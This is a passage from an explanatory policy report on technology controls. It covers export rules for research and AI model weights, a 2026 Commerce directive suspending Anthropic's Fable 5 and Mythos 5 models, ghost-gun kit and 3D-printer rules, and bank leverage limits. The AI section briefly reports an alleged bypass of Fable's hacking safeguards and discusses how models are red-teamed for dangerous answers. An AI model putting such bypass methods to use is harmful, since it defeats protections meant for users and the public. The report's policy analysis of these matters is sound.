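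Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the license requirement in court and lost in 2013. The judges found that the research had practical aims and that they should read exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to prevent the spread of weapons. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such papers need a license. In the United States, Yoshihiro Kawaoka published a similar study without a license, because the American exception depends on whether researchers intend to publish much more than on why they did the work. The Dutch test gives officials a chance to review the most dangerous papers, but European scientists must guess whether a study with an obvious medical use still counts as basic research. The license also came too late to contain the findings, because Fouchier had already described them at a conference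 and sent the paper to reviewers.

### Model weights

The closest thing in AI to a controlled blueprint is a file of *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the AI Diffusion Rule put the most advanced weights on the dual-use control list for the first time. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the control covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Published weights were exempt, as published information usually is under export controls.

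Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told enforcement officials to ignore it. The control on weights never operated before the November 2026 rule on remote access repealed it, so it offers no evidence on whether such controls work.

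Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies had imposed so few. This argument is most convincing for published models. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers already has commercial reasons to guard them, and a license requirement adds the threat of legal penalties.

### The June 2026 directive

The government's next attempt restricted the use of a model as well as the file. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with safeguards against hacking, and gave a few organizations access to a less restricted model, Mythos 5. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license to export either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive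 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers that Lutnick relied on. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the Commerce Department had never used this power. The second, under the dual-use regulations, allows BIS to inform a company that it needs a license if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. These "is informed" letters are fairly common in the chip trade, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related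 to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

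The legal dispute was over whether using a model over the internet is an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes control of the weights, of dangerous answers and of all access to the model. Export law fits the weights best, but an ordinary user never receives them. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The November rule on chips avoids this difficulty by licensing their sale.

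The government's best argument is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If enough answers let someone reproduce much of a model, access starts to resemble a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, the form a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. This is a persuasive reading of the rule, but it does not show that distillation is harmless.

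Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions on June 26, and lifted the controls on both models four days later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. A customer with employees in Canada had sued a week earlier, but the controls ended before the case could settle the legal question.

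The directive took effect within hours because the models were still on servers that Anthropic controlled. If the company had published the weights, the same letter from Lutnick would have had no effect. But export law provided no published standard for when a model is too dangerous, and no hearing before the shutdown. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and wants a law that sets out how.

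### Answers that contain controlled information

A company can check a technical drawing before sending it to a customer abroad, but a model generates an answer only when a user asks, and the company may not know that user's nationality. Khawam and Schnabel, in a passage the Cato Institute quotes, call export rules "ill-suited" to systems that produce unlimited answers for potentially anonymous users.

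The exception for published information solves only part of this problem. It covers a model's answer if the model repeats a textbook. But a model can combine public facts into something no source contains, as Morland did with the hydrogen bomb. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such combinations may be new controlled information. Read literally, the Atomic Energy Act could make a correct answer about bomb design secret from the moment a model produces it.

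Bloomfield and colleagues think export rules hurt defenders by making it harder to test models. Companies can find out whether their models give dangerous answers only by trying to get them, and many leading biosecurity experts are foreign. If a Canadian employee in San Francisco tests a model with detailed questions about making ricin, the conversation may involve technology under the dual-use rules. If an American tester shows a British colleague how a model explained weaponizing anthrax, the arms rules may apply. A license can take a month or more, while companies try to finish testing within weeks. They can delay the release, test without their foreign experts, or risk prosecution. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorization to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

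The problem is smaller under the dual-use rules, which allow sharing much biological technology with nationals of Australia Group countries without a license. The arms rules have no such exemption for biological agents. Both agencies can also approve repeated transfers to named people over several years, which would suit a permanent testing team better than an expert hired for two weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues propose clear guidance and narrow exceptions for approved testers, with records that officials can audit. They would keep some liability for companies whose public models give controlled information to foreigners, to encourage those companies to test.

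The June directive had a similar flaw. For two weeks it barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models, and Rozenshtein points out that Anthropic may have needed some of them to fix the problem that worried the government.

### How leaks compare with skill

A control on machines can survive a few failures because smuggling one lathe gives the smuggler only that lathe. The first leak of a secret file may be enough to defeat a control on it, because copying the file takes little time or money. If 200 people have access to the file and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18 percent, in the first year and 86 percent within ten years. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which can be sent over a connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two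 hours.

A document rarely contains everything its reader needs to know. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people have but cannot fully write down, such as knowing how a centrifuge sounds shortly before it fails. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found that none had succeeded from published papers alone, and that every successful team had personal contact with people who had already built one.

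*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, 1995) applies this idea to bombs, drawing on interviews with American weapon designers. If written information were enough, later programs should have been much quicker than the first. The Manhattan Project took about three years. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took more than five years from its 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test in 1952. Britain also had much less money and had to build its own reactors, so skill explains only part of the difference. Iran obtained centrifuge drawings from the Khan network in 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a full cascade until 2006, though sanctions and changes of policy contributed to that delay.

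If skill travels with people, rules on training and employment can slow the spread of a technology even after its documents have leaked. American export law once went as far as counting the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" as a release of technology (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). In principle, an engineer who had gained expertise in the United States could violate the rule by using it in a job back home. The government has since dropped that wording, and the definition of a release now focuses on inspection and oral or written exchanges.

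Controls on experts can also cause a country to lose them. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The US government kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him leave for China, where he led its missile program. Rozenshtein sees a comparable danger for AI companies, which depend heavily on foreign researchers and would struggle to hire them if every model they worked on needed a license.

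Research skill can be copied faster when it is automated. When human researchers leave a company, they take part of its skill with them, but it can take them years to train others. An AI system that can do research has much of its skill in its weights, so anyone who copies the weights also copies much of that skill. A thief would still need enough chips to run the system and engineers who could keep them working.

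## Rules on gun kits and printable gun files

In the 2010s, American companies began selling large numbers of nearly finished guns as kits. Buyers needed less skill to make a gun this way, and they could do it at home without a background check. Designers also posted files that let people print gun parts themselves. Both exposed a weakness in a 1968 law that controls guns mainly through one of their parts.

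### One regulated part

Congress passed the Gun Control Act shortly after the assassinations of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert F. Kennedy, having found that criminals could too easily get guns that police couldn't trace, often by mail order. The act requires companies that make, import or deal in guns to have a federal license, keep sales records and run background checks on private buyers. Manufacturers and importers must also mark each gun with a serial number. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained in the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) that the background checks are meant to keep guns from criminals, while the other duties help police find out who made a gun and who bought it.

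A rule covering every part of a gun would be hard to enforce, so the act treats one component, the *frame* or *receiver*, as a firearm in its own right. This is the central piece that houses the firing mechanism, and it carries the serial number. Federal law lets people buy barrels, triggers, stocks and magazines separately without a background check, so an owner can easily replace a worn barrel, but anyone who wants a whole gun must also obtain a frame.

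This made the frame a chokepoint, as long as ordinary people could not make one. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the act, has pointed out that in 1968 the equipment, materials and designs cost far too much for most individuals. Reinforced plastics and cheaper tools changed that. Because the act regulated only one part of the gun, a buyer who got an unregulated frame could buy everything else openly.

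Federal marking rules bind only licensed businesses, so federal law does not require people who make guns for their own use to add serial numbers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

### Products just below the line

A frame or receiver starts as raw metal or plastic and legally becomes a firearm at some point during manufacture. ATF used to determine that point by classifying individual products. Companies responded with "80 percent" receivers, left just unfinished enough that ATF did not count them as firearms. The percentage was a sales term with no legal meaning. Many companies sold these parts in kits with the other components and maintained that they needed no license, background checks, records or serial numbers.

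Any threshold of this kind encourages companies to design products just below it, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip. The incentive was especially strong for gun kits because a kit just below the threshold carried none of the legal burden and left the buyer only a little more work. Hobbyists enjoyed that work, but people who would have failed a background check had a stronger reason to do it, so the exemption was most valuable to the buyers Congress had wanted to exclude.

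Police sent about 1,600 guns without serial numbers, which they call *ghost guns*, to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Some of that increase probably came from officers learning to recognize and report them, but sales of kits had also grown quickly. The government told the Supreme Court that its attempts to trace the owners had been "almost entirely futile".

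### The 2022 rule

In April 2022, ATF issued a rule that extended the act's requirements to some kits and unfinished frames. A kit counts as a firearm if someone can "readily" turn it into a working gun, and an unfinished frame counts if someone can readily make it function as one. ATF defines "readily" as fairly or reasonably efficient, quick and easy, and weighs eight factors:

- the time the work takes
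- how easy it is
- the expertise it requires
- the equipment it requires
- whether the other parts are available
- the expense
- how much of the product the buyer has to change
- whether the conversion is feasible at all

ATF can also consider the instructions, tools, templates or marketing that the seller provides. The same piece of plastic might therefore count as a firearm when sold with a guide and the right tools, but not when sold alone. This makes the rule harder to evade than a test based only on the object's shape. Raw materials and unformed blocks remain exempt.

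The rule also canceled ATF's earlier decisions that particular unfinished frames were not firearms. Licensed dealers who take in an unmarked homemade gun now have to mark it within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner. Licensed dealers must also keep their sales records indefinitely instead of for 20 years. Kits stayed legal, but companies selling kits covered by the rule had to treat them like finished guns.

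### Bondi v. VanDerStok

Gun owners, manufacturers and others sued before the rule took effect. They argued that the 1968 act could not cover any kit or unfinished frame, however close it was to completion. A federal judge in Texas agreed, and the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit mostly agreed too. On March 26, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two.

The act defines a firearm as "any weapon (including a starter gun)" that fires, is designed to fire, or "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile with an explosive. Gorsuch first had to decide whether a kit could be a weapon. He reasoned that words for manufactured things often cover unfinished examples, as when someone calls a box of IKEA parts a table. He also reasoned that Congress must have had some unfinished weapons in mind, since it included objects that still need converting.

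He then used the starter gun to work out what "readily" meant. A starter gun normally fires blanks, and a person with no special knowledge can convert one in less than an hour with ordinary tools. Because Congress named starter guns in the definition, that amount of work must count as ready conversion. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" pistol kit completed it in 21 minutes, so the kit met the standard too.

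The challengers' best argument was that Congress expressly mentioned combinations of parts when it defined silencers and destructive devices, but not when it defined ordinary firearms. Gorsuch agreed that this made the firearm definition narrower, but he did not agree that it excluded every kit. On unfinished frames, he pointed out that ATF had regulated some for decades and that the challengers did not object to that earlier practice.

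Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that an object must already be a weapon before its convertibility matters, and that a box of parts is not a weapon. He also noted that the phrase about conversion appears in the clause on weapons but not in the clause on frames and receivers. This is his stronger objection, because the majority had to infer from context that "frame" includes frames that still need work. Thomas thought that Congress could have written a broader law and that any ambiguity should favor defendants. According to *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* (Howe, 2025), Justice Samuel Alito objected to the majority's legal test.

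That test limits what the Court decided. The challengers had attacked the whole rule at once, so they lost once the majority found that the act covered some products. Some kits will be too incomplete or too hard to assemble to count as weapons. Gorsuch compared finding that limit to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap, and he left the question of which kits fall outside the act for later cases.

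Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried about sellers whose products fall near this uncertain line. Most violations of the act are crimes only if the seller knew the conduct was illegal, but a seller can be guilty of skipping a background check without knowing that the law required one. Government lawyers had said they would probably not prosecute such a seller. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was less concerned, because a manufacturer can ask ATF to classify a product before selling it.

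The starter gun gives companies a rough new threshold to design around. The law covers a kit that takes under an hour to complete with household tools, but it is unclear whether it covers one that takes a whole day. Still, moving the threshold has some value, because a product that needs more time and skill will appeal to fewer buyers.

### The constitutional challenge in 2026

*VanDerStok* settled only whether ATF had authority under the act. In August 2026, Judge Reed O'Connor, who had ruled against ATF in the earlier case, held that the main definitions in the rule were unconstitutional. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026), he found them too vague because people cannot tell from the eight factors when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm, and because the factors give ATF too much discretion.

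O'Connor also found that the rule violated the Second Amendment, under which the government must show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition of regulation. Government lawyers cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. He answered that those laws dealt with explosions and defective products, whereas this rule aims to help police trace guns and keep them from people barred from having them. He added that private gunmaking was common in early America.

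His injunction protects Defense Distributed, a Texas company that sells unfinished frames, and all current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ATF could still enforce the rule against everyone else, but other sellers can gain protection by joining the foundation, so the injunction could affect much more of the market than one company.

Dealer licensing, a more basic part of the system, is also under challenge. In *United States v. Deare*, decided on November 19, 2026, a man convicted of dealing in guns without a license argued that the licensing requirement was unconstitutional. The Fifth Circuit held that the Second Amendment covers gun sales and sent the case back to the trial court, but it did not strike down the requirement. If a court eventually does, classifying a kit as a firearm will achieve much less, because the classification only brings the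 kit under the existing rules for sellers.

Any regulator that sets a threshold faces part of ATF's difficulty. With a precise line, honest companies know what they may sell, but evasive companies can design products that fall just outside it. A flexible standard is harder to design around, but people who risk prison can reasonably ask where it begins. ATF could reduce this problem by publishing more decisions on real products, though each decision would also help sellers work out how to avoid the rule.

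### Whether recoveries fell

National figures do not show a quick effect. ATF's count of suspected homemade guns that police recovered and traced rose to about 27,500 in 2023, the first full year after the rule took effect. The rise does not prove that the rule failed, because police often recover guns long after their sale and better reporting may have added to the total.

California's records are more encouraging. Police there recovered 1,572 ghost guns in 2019 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, according to Local News Matters' *New DOJ report shows substantial progress in combatting ghost guns throughout state* (2024). The California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026) counts 8,877 crime guns without recorded serial numbers in 2025, 13 percent fewer than in 2024 and 33 percent fewer than at the 2021 peak. This count also includes some factory-made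 guns with their serial numbers removed. For ghost guns alone, the governor's office reports a steeper fall of 37 percent since 2021 in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). A 37 percent fall from nearly 11,000 would leave roughly 6,900, more than four times the 2019 figure.

The federal rule does not account for all of this decline. California sued kit companies and passed its own laws, and several cities added ordinances. Gun crime was also declining, with firearm homicides down 19 percent in 2025, so police would probably have recovered fewer guns of every kind anyway. The timing suggests that restricting kit sales helped, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other factors.

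Kits were a good target for this sort of control because companies advertised them, shipped them and had assets to lose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, warned in 2024 that 3D printers and milling machines could let people make guns at home without a kit.

### From kits to files

Defense Distributed had shown in May 2013 that a gun design could spread without a physical product. Its founder, Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then told the company to remove the files, arguing that posting technical data where foreigners could read it was an unlicensed arms export. The company complied, but other websites already had copies.

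Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation sued in 2015, arguing partly that computer code is protected speech. They failed to get a preliminary injunction, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish its gun files. A group of states sued in Seattle, where a judge blocked the release the day before it was due and ruled in 2019 that the government had acted unlawfully.

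In 2020 the US government moved most ordinary guns and their technical data from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules. The usual exemption for published information does not cover gun files that are ready to run on a 3D printer or machine tool, so anyone posting one on the open internet needs a license. A court order delayed the transfer of these files until an appeals court lifted the order in 2021.

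Export law does not stop one American from giving a file to another, which is the main domestic worry, so some states have passed their own laws. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute printable gun files to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers. California allows lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute such files, with some exceptions, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). New York made sharing them a crime in 2026, with safe harbors for some uses, as Lawful Masses' *The New York Gun Ban is Coming for Your 3d Printer* explains. These laws can deter a company or a well-known designer, but they do much less to stop anonymous copies on foreign servers.

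### Printers that refuse to print guns

New York has also tried to regulate the printers themselves. Its budget law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on May 27, 2026, requires 3D printers sold in the state to include software that blocks gun parts. The gun-control group Everytown calls this the first such state requirement in its statement *New York Shuts Down the ‘Plastic Pipeline’* (2026). The software compares each design with a library of known gun parts and blocks any that are similar enough, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. The law also funds an expert panel. The sales requirement cannot take effect until the state has written detailed rules, according to the Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate*.

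California followed on September 26 with Assembly Bill 2047. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan (2026), cited an Everytown analysis of police data from twenty cities as evidence that printed guns were a growing threat. The blocking software has to recognize both guns and the parts that turn a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun.

Legislators weakened the California bill considerably before it passed. An earlier version would have banned sales of printers without the software from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), has no such crime and makes the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private standards organization. The timetable runs as follows:

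| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The state starts checking whether ASTM has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible | July 1, 2027, then every quarter |
| The state publishes its own requirements | Within 24 months of finding such a standard |
| The sales ban begins | One year after that |
| The state may stop checking if ASTM has published nothing | July 1, 2029 |

The ban could start as late as July 2030 if the state finds a suitable standard at its first check, and might not start until 2032 if it finds one only in mid-2029. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that printers people already own are exempt. Old machines will therefore remain in use for years, much like the benchtop DNA synthesizers that predate the screening rules.

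The main technical objection is that software cannot reliably distinguish gun parts from other objects. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) argues that many gun parts have the same shapes as harmless ones. A model of a hand drill looks somewhat like a pistol, and if the software allows drills, designers will make guns that look like drills. He concludes that ASTM will never publish a standard and that the law is "effectively neutered".

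Software that screens 3D-print jobs could recognize exact copies of well-known gun files, which are probably what an inexperienced user would download. Altered designs are much harder to recognize, and a stricter setting that catches more of them will also block more ordinary objects. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is for a gun part, and the software catches 90 percent of those but wrongly refuses 1 percent of everything else. In a million jobs, it would stop 90 of the 100 gun parts and 9,999 harmless prints, so more than 99 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. For even half of its refusals to be correct, it could wrongly refuse only about 1 in 11,000 harmless jobs.

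Critics also object on civil liberties grounds. Stevenson thinks people should be free to use their own tools for any purpose, and Lawful Masses describes the software as surveillance. The surveillance concern depends on the design. A printer that checks files against a library stored inside it reveals nothing to anyone, but the library would need frequent updates. Sending each file to a company's server would allow checks against a current library, but the company could then see everything its customers make.

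A DNA supplier can refuse to ship an order, but the owner of a printer that is supposed to block guns controls the machine, and can try to change its software or buy a different printer. Blocking loses much of its effect because the person making the gun is also its user, so there is no gun seller with a license or business to lose. The printer company is still a seller, but it sells a general tool and never sees the finished object.

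Home gunmakers still have to buy some things, such as ammunition, and governments can regulate those sales. California, for instance, requires background checks for ammunition purchases.

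## Leverage limits in finance

Unlike making a gun at home, which people can do in secret, borrowing requires a lender, who keeps a record of the loan. Since the 1930s governments have used those records to limit *leverage*, the ratio of a firm's assets to its own capital. The firm borrows to fund the rest of its assets. Leverage is the clearest case of an amplifier, and its effect on a single firm can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

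### How borrowing enlarges a loss

Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and has borrowed 95 to pay for them. Its capital is 5 and its leverage is 20 to 1. If the assets fall 2 percent to 98, the firm still owes 95, so its capital falls to 3 and its leverage rises to almost 33 to 1. To get back to 20 to 1, it can hold only 60 in assets, so it has to sell 38 and use the money to repay debt.

A firm with capital of 10 and a limit of 10 to 1 would suffer the same loss of 2. It would have capital of 8, could hold 80, and would have to sell only 18. In general:

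*forced sale = loss × (leverage − 1)*

Raising new capital would avoid the sale, but investors are rarely keen to supply it just after a loss.

Sales on this scale push prices down, causing new losses for everyone who owns the same assets. Suppose every 100 of sales takes 2 off the value of what firms still hold. The first firm's sale of 38 causes a further loss of 0.76, which forces another sale of 14.4. At 20 to 1, each round of sales is 38 percent as large as the one before, and sales total about 61. At 10 to 1, each round is 18 percent as large, and sales total about 22. If every 100 of sales took more than about 5.3 off the value of remaining holdings, the rounds at 20 to 1 would not shrink. Selling would stop only when the firms failed or an outsider, usually a central bank, started buying.

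The main argument for having a regulator set leverage limits is that a firm choosing how much to borrow has little reason to count the losses its sales would impose on others.

### The leverage cycle

The economist John Geanakoplos developed the best-known theory of how leverage builds up and collapses. According to a Wall Street Journal profile quoted in *Booms, Busts, and the Leverage Cycle* (2009), the theory began with a crisis in 1998 at the investment fund where he was a partner. A lender abruptly demanded more *margin*, the share of a purchase that a borrower pays for with its own money. The partners scrambled to sell securities, and the fund nearly went under.

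Geanakoplos (2010) told the American inquiry into the financial crisis that he thought most economists had been wrong to concentrate on interest rates. He used an example from Shakespeare, saying that people remember the pound of flesh Shylock required as collateral but not the interest he charged.

*The Leverage Cycle* (Geanakoplos, 2010) shows the mechanism with a numerical example. An asset will pay 100 unless two pieces of bad news arrive in a row, in which case it will pay 20. Investors disagree about how likely that is, and the optimists borrow to buy from everyone else. The price starts at 95. Lenders know the asset would still sell for 69 after one piece of bad news, so they can safely lend 69 against it, and a buyer needs only 26 of their own money.

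Then the first bad news arrives. The next bad news could cut the asset's value to 20, so lenders will now lend only 20 against it. The original buyers owe 69 on an asset worth 69, so they have lost everything. The new buyers are less optimistic and have to put up 49 of their own money. The price has fallen by 26, but an investor who expected good news 87 percent of the time would have lowered their valuation by only about 9. The rest of the fall happened because the optimists were wiped out and lenders tightened their terms.

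Fostel and Geanakoplos (2014), in *Endogenous Collateral Constraints and the Leverage Cycle*, link borrowing limits to volatility. Lenders accept smaller down payments when markets are quiet, so leverage is highest when a shock seems least likely. A leverage limit that stays fixed in quiet times would interrupt this process, though the theory doesn't specify what the limit should be.

### Limits on investors and banks

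The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gave the Federal Reserve power to set margin requirements on loans for buying stocks. Many investors in the 1920s had put down a small fraction of the price, and Congress blamed this for part of the 1929 crash. The Fed varied the requirement between 40 and 100 percent until 1974 and has left it at 50 percent since, which limits a buyer to 2-to-1 leverage at the time of purchase. Economists still disagree about whether changing the requirement calmed the market.

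Banks operate with far more leverage than that. Their main international limit comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, which agreed on it after the 2008 crisis. The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* defines it as:

*leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital / total exposure*

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. The ratio of this capital to total exposure must be at least 3 percent, so a bank can have exposures of up to about 33 times its capital. Total exposure covers the assets on the balance sheet, derivatives, short-term loans backed by securities, and commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet. Collateral and guarantees generally don't reduce the total. One of the committee's stated aims is to prevent "destabilising deleveraging processes", the forced sales described above.

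The United States went further in 2014 with an *enhanced supplementary leverage ratio* for its largest banks, and relaxed it from April 2026. The federal bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC) set out the terms in their joint *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025).

| Rule | Minimum ratio | Leverage allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Basel minimum | 3% | 33 to 1 |
| Largest US banking groups, 2014 rule | 5% | 20 to 1 |
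| Their deposit-taking banks, 2014 rule | 6% | 17 to 1 |
| Largest US banking groups, 2026 rule | 3% plus half the group's surcharge | 25 to 1 if the surcharge is 2% |
| Their deposit-taking banks, 2026 rule | The same, but never above 4% | At least 25 to 1 |

The surcharge is extra capital that regulators require from a group whose failure would damage the whole financial system.

### Plain ratios and risk weights

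The 2026 change was the latest step in an old dispute over plain and *risk-weighted* capital rules. A plain ratio counts a government bond and a risky loan equally, while a risk-weighted rule multiplies the value of each asset by a number that reflects its risk. Under a plain ratio of 5 percent, a bank that swaps 100 of government bonds for 100 of corporate loans still needs capital of 5. Under an 8 percent risk-weighted rule, with weights of zero for the bonds and 100 percent for the loans, the same swap raises the requirement from 0 to 8.

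Bowman (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that the enhanced ratio had often constrained large banks more than the risk-weighted rules did, although regulators meant it as a backstop to those rules. A bank in that position has a reason to give up safe, low-profit business such as trading US Treasury bonds. After the Treasury market seized up in March 2020, the Fed left Treasuries and deposits at the Fed out of the calculation from April 1, 2020, to the end of March 2021.

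Risk weights depend on regulators' judgment, which can be wrong. Before 2008, regulators gave top-rated mortgage securities a weight of 20 percent. With a capital requirement of 8 percent, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of these securities, which allowed leverage of more than 60 to 1 on the assets at the center of the crisis. European banks held Greek government bonds at a weight of zero until private owners lost over half the face value in 2012. Banks also have an incentive to look for assets whose weights understate their risk. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who voted against the 2026 rule, wrote that this is "precisely what leverage ratios are designed to block" (Barr (2025), *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*).

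In the formula for forced sales, the size of the sale depends on the loss and on leverage, which helps explain why regulators use both risk weights and a plain leverage ratio. Risk weights are an attempt to predict the loss, and the plain ratio limits how much leverage can multiply it, which matters most when the prediction is wrong.

The regulators and Barr also disagreed about how much the new rule loosened capital requirements. He calculated that requirements would fall by $219 billion, or 28 percent, at the deposit-taking banks, but by only $13 billion, or 1.4 percent, for the groups that own them. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) emphasized the second figure, because the groups generally could not pay out the capital released at their banks to outside shareholders. Barr replied that only the risk-weighted rules kept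 the groups' decline small. Under the leverage ratio alone, their requirement fell by about $209 billion. His concern had a practical basis, because by June 2026 the Fed was finishing its consultation on a proposal to lower large banks' capital requirements further, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026).

In October, Bowman said that banks were using the extra room under the looser rule to hold more Treasuries (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). Supporters had predicted this, but one critic of the proposal had pointed out that banks and dealers more than doubled their exposure to Treasuries, relative to other assets, in a decade under the stricter rule. The increase also doesn't settle Barr's objection that banks that use up their spare capital in normal times won't have it in a panic. Another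 critic suggested raising the risk-weighted requirements instead, which would have made the leverage ratio a backstop again without reducing any bank's capital.

American policy for small banks has moved towards a simple leverage ratio. A community bank can skip the risk-weighted calculations if it meets a single minimum ratio, which by law must be set between 8 and 10 percent. After an overhaul in 2026, 348 more banks could choose this option and only 60 community banks could not, according to *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks* (Walker, 2026). A simple rule works better when regulators can set a high ratio, because errors about the risk of particular assets then matter less.

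### Caps on household borrowing

Many governments also limit how much households can borrow, mostly for homes. A *loan-to-value* cap of 80 percent means that a buyer must put down at least 20 on a house worth 100. A *debt-to-income* cap limits debt to a multiple of earnings. If the house rises to 120 in a boom, the loan-to-value cap lets the next buyer borrow 96 instead of 80, while the debt-to-income limit does not change unless incomes rise too.

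The effect of these caps is hard to measure because governments tend to tighten them when credit is growing fast, which can make an effective cap seem to have no effect. In *Digging Deeper*, Alam, Alter and colleagues (2019) built a database of such policies in 134 countries from 1990 to 2016, with average loan-to-value limits for 66 of those countries. They gave less weight to changes that were probably responses to the credit boom.

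Alam and colleagues found that when a cap was cut by less than 10 percentage points, each point of the cut reduced household credit growth by about 0.7 points over the following year. For cuts of 10 to 25 points, each point reduced it by only about 0.4 points. Lowering a cap from 90 to 85 percent would therefore slow credit growth by about 3.5 points, and lowering it from 90 to 75 percent would slow it by about 6 points, not the 10.5 implied by the first rate. Household spending fell much less, by around 0.1 points for each point of the cut. They suggest that large cuts may lead borrowers to turn to foreign or non-bank lenders.

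*Borrower-Based Macroprudential Measures and Credit Growth* (Malovaná, Hodula and colleagues, 2024) collected over 700 estimates from 34 studies. On average, introducing or changing a cap reduced annual credit growth by 1.6 percentage points. But researchers were more likely to report results that showed the expected effect, and correcting for this in a subset of 422 comparable estimates reduced the figure to between 0.6 and 1.1 points. Caps based on income reduced credit more than loan-to-value caps, and using both kinds together had more than twice the effect of a loan-to-value cap alone.

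These figures don't account for the size of each change in a cap, so they can't be compared directly with those of Alam and colleagues. Both studies suggest that caps slow borrowing, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither measures whether caps prevent crises, which is harder to test because crises are rare.

### Where the borrowing goes instead

Some of the borrowing that regulators prevent at banks moves to non-banks. Claessens, Cornelli and colleagues (2021), in *Do macroprudential policies affect non-bank financial intermediation?*, compared 24 jurisdictions from 2002 to 2017. They counted how often each jurisdiction tightened or loosened its rules over five years, and tracked the assets of banks and of non-banks whose activities carry similar risks, such as finance companies and some investment funds. One extra tightening was associated with a fall of about 2 percent in bank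 assets and a rise of about 5 percent in non-bank assets. Among finance companies and similar lenders, the rise was about 18 percent.

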